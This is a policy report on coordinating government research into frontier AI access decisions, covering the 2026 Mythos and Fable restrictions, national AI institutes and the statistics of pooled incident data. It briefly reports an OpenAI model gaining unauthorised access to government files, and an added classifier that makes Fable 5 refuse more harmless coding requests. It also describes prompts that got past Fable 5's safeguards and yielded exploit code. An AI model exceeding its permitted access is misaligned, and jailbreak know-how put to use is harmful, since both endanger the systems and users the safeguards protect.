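# Coordinating government research on the effects of frontier AI access decisions

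## What access decisions are and why governments were asked to study them

An access decision is a choice about who may use or inspect which parts of an AI model, how, and on what conditions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most of these choices when they launch a model. Governments make others, by asking to test a model before release or by restricting who may have it. These decisions affect many people besides a company's customers. A release can give criminals a new tool and security teams a new defence, and it can help firms in one country while firms in a neighbouring country go without it. It also determines whether outside researchers can examine the model. An access decision's effects on the world are called its downstream effects.

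There was little evidence about the effects of access decisions when Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) asked governments to help gather more, partly by coordinating research. Their position paper, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, has no data of its own, but it provides usable terms and a timetable.

### The elements of an access decision

Kembery and colleagues break access into three elements. The *model aspects* are what a developer could share, namely the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves), code, training data and outputs. An *access style* is the kind of interaction the developer allows. Drawing on earlier work by Bucknall and Robert Trager, they name sampling (sending prompts and reading the replies), inspecting, modifying and fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). An *access group* is a set of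 users with the same access, such as company staff, government testers, outside auditors, academics or the general public.

A developer may make several such choices for one model. Kembery and Reed (2024) call the full set of choices an *access regime* in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*. Their example is a company that gives the weights to a government institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model through an API (an interface through which other software can call the model), and gives the public a chat window. Whether that model is "open" depends on who wants access and what they want to do with it.

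The elements in this scheme are less separate than they look. Users with access to one aspect can sometimes learn about another, and Kembery and colleagues cite research that extracted parts of a commercial language model just by interacting with it. A developer that allows prompting therefore also gives users slight access to other aspects of the model. Kembery and colleagues call the existing lists of access styles provisional, which seems right.

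### One model, four offers

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software and first offers it through a public chat service. This gives everybody (the group) access to the model's output (the aspect) through prompting (the style). Because the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can change nearly everything about this access later. It can tighten the filters, ban an account, remove a capability that turned out to be harmful, or close the service, but it can't take back answers that people have already saved.

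A developer could also sell a fine-tuning service, where customers upload their own examples and the developer trains a private variant of the model on them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that the developer can permit some changes and block others because the customer never holds a copy of the model. The developer can also end this service. If the variants run on its own machines, customers then lose access to them, and businesses lose the products they built on them. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments consider help for "victims of access retraction", and these businesses would be obvious candidates.

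Restricted access is a narrower offer, in which a developer gives vetted security firms a version with fewer safeguards so that they can look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. The developer can revoke a firm's access at any time. However, people who were never approved may also use the model, since a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share passwords or screens with others, as Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The firms also keep the vulnerabilities they find. They need these findings to defend their systems, but if an employee sells them, revoking the firm's access will not undo the sale.

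Finally, the developer could post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The developer can later delete its download page and stop issuing updates, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards and share the result. Ordinary computers can't run the largest models, but this only reduces the number of people who can use a copy. Weights can also leak before the developer plans to release them. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

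The offers also differ in what anyone can learn afterwards. A developer that hosts a model can track its users and their activity. Once copies of the weights circulate, developers and governments can no longer see who uses the model or for what. Kembery and colleagues note the paradox that openness about a model can reduce transparency about its use. Downloadable weights do help research on the model itself, because outsiders can run tests that a chat window rules out. But releasing weights is the access decision that is hardest to reverse, and its downstream effects are the hardest to study afterwards, which is a good argument for doing some of the research beforehand.

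### From GPT-2 to restricted release

The practice of releasing a language model in stages goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's own account. OpenAI had built four sizes of the model and at first published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It held back the others because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the announcement.

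OpenAI used the delay to look for effects. It partnered with four universities and institutes. Cornell studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the model's text. OpenAI staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, and it had died down by mid-May. This "minimal evidence of misuse" was one of the company's reasons for releasing the larger versions.

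The monitoring provided some evidence, but not very strong evidence. As Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, watching public forums won't reveal a state agency or a competent criminal group. They thought governments and specialist firms were better equipped to deal with the most skilled attackers. The monitoring also had no comparison group of people without access, so it could not show whether GPT-2 had changed the amount of disinformation in the world. And the company was judging the effects of its own decision. Its control over access was incomplete, since students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2 on their own during those months, and one group published a similar model.

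Shevlane set out a theory of *structured access*, in which developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it without giving them a file they could copy. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Structured access requires use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own. To show why halfway measures fail, he cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online got full use of the model, while the rest could not produce any text. Shevlane argues that no amount of disclosure of this kind of know-how would allow only the good uses. He also argues that structured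 access need not leave companies in charge, because governments could regulate decisions about access.

Solaiman set out a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Toward the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but it is harder for the developer to control the risks. Her survey of systems from 2018 to 2022 found that large companies moved toward the closed end after GPT-2, while the most open systems tended to come from smaller organisations founded on a principle of openness.

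In 2026 developers restricted access to models that are unusually good at hacking. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI set up a tiered scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes this as consolidating what OpenAI began in 2019, except that governments had now started to intervene. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. The commentary also complains that some security researchers in these schemes are unsure what type of access they have received, which a study comparing users with and without access would need to know.

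### What the 2024 paper found missing

Kembery and colleagues start from the claim that allowing either too much or too little access to a model can do harm. Too much access may make a model easier to jailbreak (to get past its safeguards by prompting or fine-tuning) and may permanently spread an unsafe model around the world. Too little may leave valuable uses undeveloped and concentrate power over AI in a few hands. They mention that users of languages with little training data could lose out if nobody may fine-tune a model to improve it in their language. Too little access could also delay safety research while models are still fairly harmless and researchers could study them at low risk.

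They argue that decision-makers can't weigh these downsides because hardly anyone has measured them. The biggest gap is in evidence on marginal effects, specifically the uplift from a given access style, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they have. Without this evidence, the debate relies on theoretical risks and benefits.

The available concepts make this worse, because people apply "open source" to very different arrangements, which may have little to do with open-source software. Some argue that replacing "open versus closed" with a gradient also has a drawback, because it suggests that usefulness and danger rise evenly with each step toward openness. They may not; for example, fine-tuning might matter a great deal for one kind of misuse and hardly at all for another.

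Their last complaint is that most earlier research focused on whether to release a model to the public, and in particular whether to release the weights. It barely covered company staff, outside auditors, national AI institutes or governments as access groups, or new combinations of styles. The restricted releases of 2026 fall in that neglected area.

The weaker part of the paper is its case that more research would change decisions. It argues that experts are uncertain enough for evidence to change their minds, that the institutions that could gather this evidence already exist, and that AI research has influenced policy before. Its examples of influence are compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it needs) and structured access itself. Policymakers took up both as ideas, whereas the proposed research would have to measure effects and change someone's mind about a release. Solaiman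 had also argued the year before that waiting for long-term evidence of consequences is infeasible for high-risk and powerful systems. The proposal survives this objection, since quick studies can inform a decision and slow ones can inform the next, but anyone planning a research programme has to specify which kind it will produce.

### What it asked for

The paper addresses testing organisations, developers, governments and international bodies separately. Testers, for example, should compare how well the same model performs and resists jailbreaks under different access styles, and then compare what novices and experts get out of it. The paper includes governments because developers may lack both the information and the incentive to make good access decisions, and international bodies because a bad release in one country puts all the others at risk.

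| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Within 6 months: support national institutes in testing the risks of different access styles; consult developers; work toward international consensus | Within 12 months: investigate how access styles affect the wider AI ecosystem; possibly coordinate outside research on downstream effects | From 18 months: consider regulation; consider help for people whom access decisions harm |
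| International bodies, such as the UN and OECD | Within 12 months: host discussions on evidence-based access governance, for instance at AI summits | Within 24 months: encourage states to require good access practice of their companies; identify disagreements about facts and about values | From 36 months: support joint commitments, including how to divide the testing of new models and how to verify agreements |

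The 12-month step for governments was due at the end of 2025, and the 24-month step for international bodies is due at the end of 2026, counting from December 2024.

The paper gives oddly little detail on coordination. Its introduction presents coordinated government research on downstream effects as one of four main recommendations, but in the detailed advice Kembery and colleagues say only that governments "might coordinate further third party research", with economic uplift and cybersecurity as examples. They don't say who would lead or pay for it, which questions should come first, whether countries would run one study together or several side by side, or how a government without access to a model could take part. An appendix on open problems includes the question of which organisations are best placed for which roles, so they were aware of the gap, and filling it means starting from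 the bodies that exist.

### The bodies that could do the work

A national AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. Much of its value lies in pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its general release. Some institutes have to request access to a model for this testing, while one can require it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science department, with more than 100 technical staff. It advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. It claims no legal power to demand a model and works with developers by agreement, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

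The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, and lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among its tasks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three of these agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. An executive order of 2 June keeps the arrangement voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order provides for developers to give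 the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make review by the National Security Agency mandatory, but it is still in committee.

CAISI probably couldn't lead a joint study, though one would expect it to because the United States is the home government of most leading developers, meaning the government with legal authority over them. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, reported that CAISI had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so partners abroad can't build on its findings.

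The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain the models for evaluation and fine providers that break the rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These powers also cover providers based outside the EU. The unit that exercises them had only 36 people when they took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. A company may show more of its work to an institute it cooperates with voluntarily than a regulator could make it disclose.

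The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links these bodies with others. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network has no power over developers, so each member brings whatever access it has at home. It has run joint tests, and in 2026 it finished its first guidance on good practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's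 full abilities and log the runs, all of which concern what a model can do in a test. It does not cover effects outside the test, such as whether hospitals that got a model in March suffered fewer break-ins by December than hospitals that had to wait.

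## How governments restricted one another's access in 2026

Governments need access to the models to study access decisions together, and most depend on foreign companies for it. Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction of 2026. The United States, the home government of Anthropic and OpenAI, then twice limited what those companies could share abroad. It issued a legal order in June and withdrew it after 18 days, then made a request in September that it had reportedly dropped by mid-October.

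### Europe's wait for Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The company warned that the model might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). It formed Project Glasswing to let them do so. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly 50 organisations had the model at first, and by June they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

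Most of these partners were American, and the European Commission was not among them. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that it had spent weeks asking for the model without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, by contrast, offered its own cyber model to the Commission's AI Office and to European businesses and governments. Regnier also said that once the AI Office's new legal powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos if it needed to, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

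Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg and CNBC, reports that the US government had blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to admit more organisations, on national security grounds, and that Anthropic would not give any foreign government access without US clearance. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was Anthropic's choice, but a researcher who recorded it as a developer's decision would be at least partly wrong.

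The Commission's persistence brought brief success. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get the model. The next day, Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations to Glasswing.

### The executive order of 2 June

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may volunteer "covered frontier models" for a government preview of up to 30 days before giving "other trusted partners" access. The government helps choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities.

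Some commentaries, including Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), describe the preview as 30 days before general release rather than before the partners' access. The difference matters to a foreign institute that tests models before release, because it would be a trusted partner at best and would start after the US government. The order doesn't mention foreign governments, and American officials and companies decide whether the UK's AISI or the EU's AI Office becomes a trusted partner.

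The number of days seems to have been negotiated. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Agencies then had 60 days to build the scheme, so it did not exist yet when a dispute broke out ten days later, and the Commerce Department used export controls instead.

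### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against hacking tasks, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to have a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports", which are transfers of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too.

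The directive did not bar American citizens from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic says the technique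 amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

To support this, Anthropic repeated the test on eight other models. It found that many less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that all eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the directive took very little capability away from adversaries, who could have used another of these models. But Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, which is a reason for some caution. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI researchers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

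Members of Congress didn't know what evidence the government had either. On 18 June a bipartisan group of four wrote to Lutnick, and Representative Sam Liccardo's office published the letter as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They understood the directive to be an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence, and they asked for the facts behind the finding of a "military intelligence" risk. They also asked who had done the technical evaluation, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

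On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed himself, allowing organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list reportedly covered around 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had resolved the original concern.

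Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but Glasswing's foreign partners had to keep waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, yet it was still "coordinating" with the government about when it could, so the government evidently still had influence over access after the legal order ended.

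The EU gained access to Mythos at the start of June and lost it within days. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration and spoken with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. The Next Web (2026) concluded that whether the EU regained access to the models would depend on Washington.

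### The September request to withhold models from the UK

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. AISI confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of public release only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

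On 24 September Politico reported a broader restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, "because they're American companies", and described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The reports mention no dangerous finding about any model. A British official confirmed the request the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the British government played down its importance.

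By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, the Telegraph reported. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, so they may not have included Mythos 5.1. He said in a speech that ministers had spent weeks negotiating to "retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Asked about access, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

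| Model | Who restricted access | Who went without | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with reported US objections to wider access | EU bodies, among others | About eight weeks from 7 April |
| Fable 5 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users | All users | 19 days, to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users | About 100 listed US organisations | At least two weeks, from 12 June |
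| Mythos 5 | The same, then Anthropic in talks with the US government | Foreign Glasswing partners | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, in talks with the US government | Every organisation outside the US | From early September; no announced end |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models | The companies, at the White House's request | AISI | Reported on 24 September, reportedly over by 11 October |

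Even a government with pre-deployment access may learn about a model late. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November. According to a summary by Inc. Russia (2026), they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Burnham responded by opening AISI's expertise to other countries and promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

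### Why a home government wants to go first

The American case for first review is based on the time needed to fix software flaws. A new model might find a flaw in the software that controls a town's water pumps. If an attacker gets the model before the utility fixes the flaw, the town may lose its water. A government with thousands of such utilities would therefore want to finish repairs before the model spreads. Each additional organisation with access also makes it more likely that someone will leak the model or a list of the flaws it found.

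The order of 2 June follows this reasoning. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can't afford large security teams, and a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix flaws together. On this view, partners do get access, but later. Some government has to be first, and the United States, as the companies' home government, would take much of the blame if one of their models did serious damage.

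The head start a government needs depends on how quickly it fixes weaknesses in its systems. Narayan said that Britain's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a known weakness in government systems from 50 days to eight. A government that takes eight days could finish well within a 30-day preview, but one that takes 50 would still be working when the partners got the model.

Officials can also make a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on within a day of getting permission, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. An official who sees even a small chance that a jailbreak is serious may therefore think a suspension of two or three weeks is worthwhile. Officials would also have good reason to keep the details secret, because a published jailbreak shows others how to use it. The June pressure led Anthropic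 to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless coding requests.

Governments also have less public-spirited motives for going first, such as gaining leverage over the company. The June dispute ended with Anthropic promising the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication. Anthropic said some of this continued existing work, but Lutnick presented the company's cooperation as a reason for lifting the controls, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported on.

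Intelligence agencies also have an interest in restricting partners' access. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A software flaw is useful for spying until somebody fixes it, and a partner with the same model might find and fix it. There is no public evidence that this interest influenced the decisions of 2026, but if it did, a partner's good behaviour would not remove it.

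### What partners lose by going second

A partner government, like the home government, wants early access so that it can make repairs in time. How much it loses by going second therefore depends mostly on how long it has the model before attackers can get it. If AISI waits 30 days for US testing and then has the model for 30 days before the public release, Britain loses little. If the release immediately follows the US review, British defenders get the model on the same day as attackers. The September request, as reported, tied AISI's wait to the end of US testing and gave no number of days, so Britain could not know how much time it would have before the release.

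Partners are also affected by models they can't examine. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

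The home government also loses out when it makes a partner wait. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If AISI can start only after the US review, American officials have to reach their conclusions without a second opinion from the better-funded institute.

A partner that has lost access overnight has reason to look for a supplier that can't cut it off. RUSI points to a British coalition, including the defence firms BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and to Singapore's national programme, which builds on the Chinese open-weight family Qwen. An open-weight model may be less capable, but its weights can't be recalled once released. This makes releasing them risky, but it also appeals to governments that distrust Washington. The EU could instead use the AI Office's power to demand models. That power is untested against a US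 export control, and a company subject to both would face contradictory orders.

### The objections to Washington's approach

RUSI accepts that these models matter for security and that governments may legitimately want to see them early, but it objects to how they decide. The AI Office works under a published law, but the US threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell why one model crosses it and another does not. RUSI also criticises "trusted partner" as a political label rather than a technical one. The term doesn't specify an access style, so a trusted partner might be allowed to send prompts, to test the model with its safeguards off, or to do something in between. RUSI also asks whether 30 days is the minimum that a cyber review needs or just "the period that proved negotiable". The bargaining over 14, 30 and 90 days suggests the second.

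RUSI worries most about capture, meaning that a government can shape what a company offers because each company negotiates alone. Anthropic was badly placed to resist in June. The Department of War had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were in court over the label. A shared public standard would give companies something to cite when they refuse a government's demands, though it would not end the pressure.

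Chatham House objects mainly to unpredictable access decisions, which it argues confuse markets. It also argues that restricting a valuable technology won't fully stop its spread. Blocking a model just before release doesn't slow the development of the next one either. Shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared emergency such as a financial crash.

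The argument about spread is weaker than the others. First review helps defenders even if it slows the spread by only a few weeks, and a hosted model with vetted users can probably be held that long. The other criticisms are convincing, but they apply much more to the June directive than to first review itself. The directive sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. It locked out European defenders and Anthropic's foreign engineers over a technique that, if Anthropic's tests are right, worked just as well on models that stayed available worldwide. A published rule that gave the US government 30 days before admitting named foreign institutes would keep most of the head start and answer most of the objections. Anthropic itself says government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

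### What this means for a joint study

If AISI and CAISI had begun a twelve-week study on 9 June, with security teams at British and American hospitals using Mythos 5, both countries' teams would have lost the model three days later. American hospitals on Lutnick's list would have got it back after about two weeks. British hospitals would still have been waiting at the end of June, with no date for its return. Moving the British researchers to Washington would not have helped at first, because the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States. The study team would have kept the answers it had already saved, but the law might have limited what the two governments could exchange.

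Secrecy about why a government withdrew a model would cause a different problem, because researchers need to know the reason to interpret their results. If the government saw signs of harm, the study loses the weeks in which harm was most likely, and the remaining data make the model look safer than it is. If the government withdrew it over a dispute with the company, the missing weeks are much like any others, so the study has less data but is not necessarily misleading. In June, the British half of the team could not have found out the reason, and the American half might have known it but been forbidden to tell them.

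## What governments gain and lose by pooling research

Governments that pool research agree on one study design, collect the same data and analyse it together, instead of doing their own research and sending each other the results. A joint study can lose half its data when one government withdraws a model, so governments need a good reason to pool their research.

Governments have four main arguments for pooling research. First, access decisions have effects across borders. Second, each country tends to underfund the research because its findings are a public good. Third, differences between countries allow comparisons that no country could make alone. Fourth, larger samples can detect smaller and rarer effects. The fourth argument most clearly requires pooled data, but it applies to fewer questions than one might expect.

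### Effects and comparisons across borders

Suppose an American company posts a model's weights, and a criminal group in a second country retrains the model and uses it to lock a hospital's patient records in a third. The United States knows when the company released the weights, police in the second country may know about the group, and the hospital's government knows about the damage. None of them could connect the release to the damage from its own records alone. Kembery and colleagues also expect countries with different access policies to undermine one another. A government gains little by restricting a model if a company in another country publishes an equally capable one.

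Cross-border harm is therefore a good reason to combine incident records, but a weaker reason to do other research jointly. If Kenya wants to know whether a model helps its clinics diagnose malaria, it needs data from Kenyan clinics, which it can collect without Japan's help.

Countries can also serve as comparison groups for one another when a model reaches them at different times, as American and foreign users of Mythos 5 did by accident in June. This works only if both countries were already recording the same outcomes in the same way, which requires common definitions but not a joint laboratory or budget.

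### Who pays for findings that everyone can use

A public good is something one country can use without leaving less for others, and from which no country can be excluded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example and contrasts it with a club good, such as a satellite network, which also doesn't run out but whose owners can exclude people. The paper examines whether AI safety as a whole is a public good, but the term fits published findings better. If Britain's AISI publishes a study showing that fine-tuning gives novices little help with some attack, Kenya can use the result for free and Britain loses nothing.

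Each country has a reason to let others pay for shared research. Suppose a study costs £10 million and is worth £3 million to each of ten countries. It is worth £30 million in total, but any country that paid for it alone would lose £7 million. If all ten split the cost, each pays £1 million and comes out £2 million ahead. However, each would do better if the other nine paid. An agreement to share costs therefore has to offer contributors something extra, such as access to the data six months early, which makes the findings a club good for those six months.

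Underfunding isn't inevitable, though. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the "privileged group", economist Mancur Olson's term for actors who gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. If the £10 million study were worth £12 million to Britain, Britain would pay and the other nine would benefit. Car safety is a real example, though Frazier (2024) describes it for another purpose in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. American insurers paid for crash tests because safer cars meant fewer claims, and the institute that runs the tests makes the results widely available.

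The public-good argument also applies only to findings that governments are willing to publish. Blomquist and colleagues point to a tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. A list of software flaws found by a model helps both defenders and attackers, so a government will want to keep it within a club. More money would produce more such lists without making them public.

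Governments can waste money by duplicating research as well as by underfunding it. Brookings' 2021 report *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* argues that without cooperation, governments will duplicate investments and all end up worse off. Duplication and underfunding could easily occur at once. Ten institutes might run similar tests on a new model in the same week, because the tests are quick and ministers want the answers, while nobody pays to study hospitals for a year after the release. A shared list of planned studies would prevent much of the duplication, but someone would still need to fund the hospital study.

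### Ruling out rare incidents

Serious incidents may be so rare that a country sees none while it studies a model. Drug researchers have the same problem with side effects, and governments could borrow their rule of thumb. If n independent deployments produce no serious incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3/n, where a deployment is one organisation's use of a model for one year. To derive this, suppose each deployment has a chance p of leading to a serious incident. The chance of seeing none in n deployments is then (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

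A country that monitors 1,000 deployments and sees no serious incident can rule out rates above 0.3%. Ten such countries that pool their results have 10,000 deployments and can rule out rates above 0.03%. If 200,000 organisations then adopt the model, pooling lowers the upper limit on expected incidents from 600 a year to 60. A small country could not learn this alone, however much it spent, because it doesn't have 10,000 hospitals or banks to monitor.

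The result is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. With 100 deployments, the bound is 3% even if the model is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. A minister who hears "up to 3%" may restrict a model over a figure that is high only because the study was small.

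The pooled figure is also an average. If one of the ten countries has old hospital software and an incident rate of 0.1%, while the other nine have a rate of zero, the average is 0.01%. The pooled study then has about a 37% chance of finding no incidents, in which case its upper bound of 0.03% would be less than a third of the real rate in that country. Governments could calculate a separate bound for each country, as drug researchers can for each age group or sex, but each bound would then be back at 0.3%, so the country with the old software would learn very little about its own risk from pooling.

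The quality of monitoring matters as much as the number of deployments. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a study that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If monitors catch only one incident in ten, the bound becomes 3/(0.1 × n), so 10,000 deployments give the same bound as 1,000 where monitors catch every incident. Ten governments could therefore lose the whole benefit of pooling through poor monitoring.

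A report of no incidents is even harder to interpret, because the country may have had none or may not have looked for them. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies*, which combines trials of a type of genetic medicine, handles this problem by including only the studies that reported on the side effect in question. Governments should likewise count a country's report of zero incidents only if the country was looking for that kind of incident.

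The rule also assumes that deployments fail independently. If a thousand hospitals use the model through one supplier's software, their deployments may all fail on the same day, so for this purpose they are closer to one deployment than to a thousand.

### Detecting small effects

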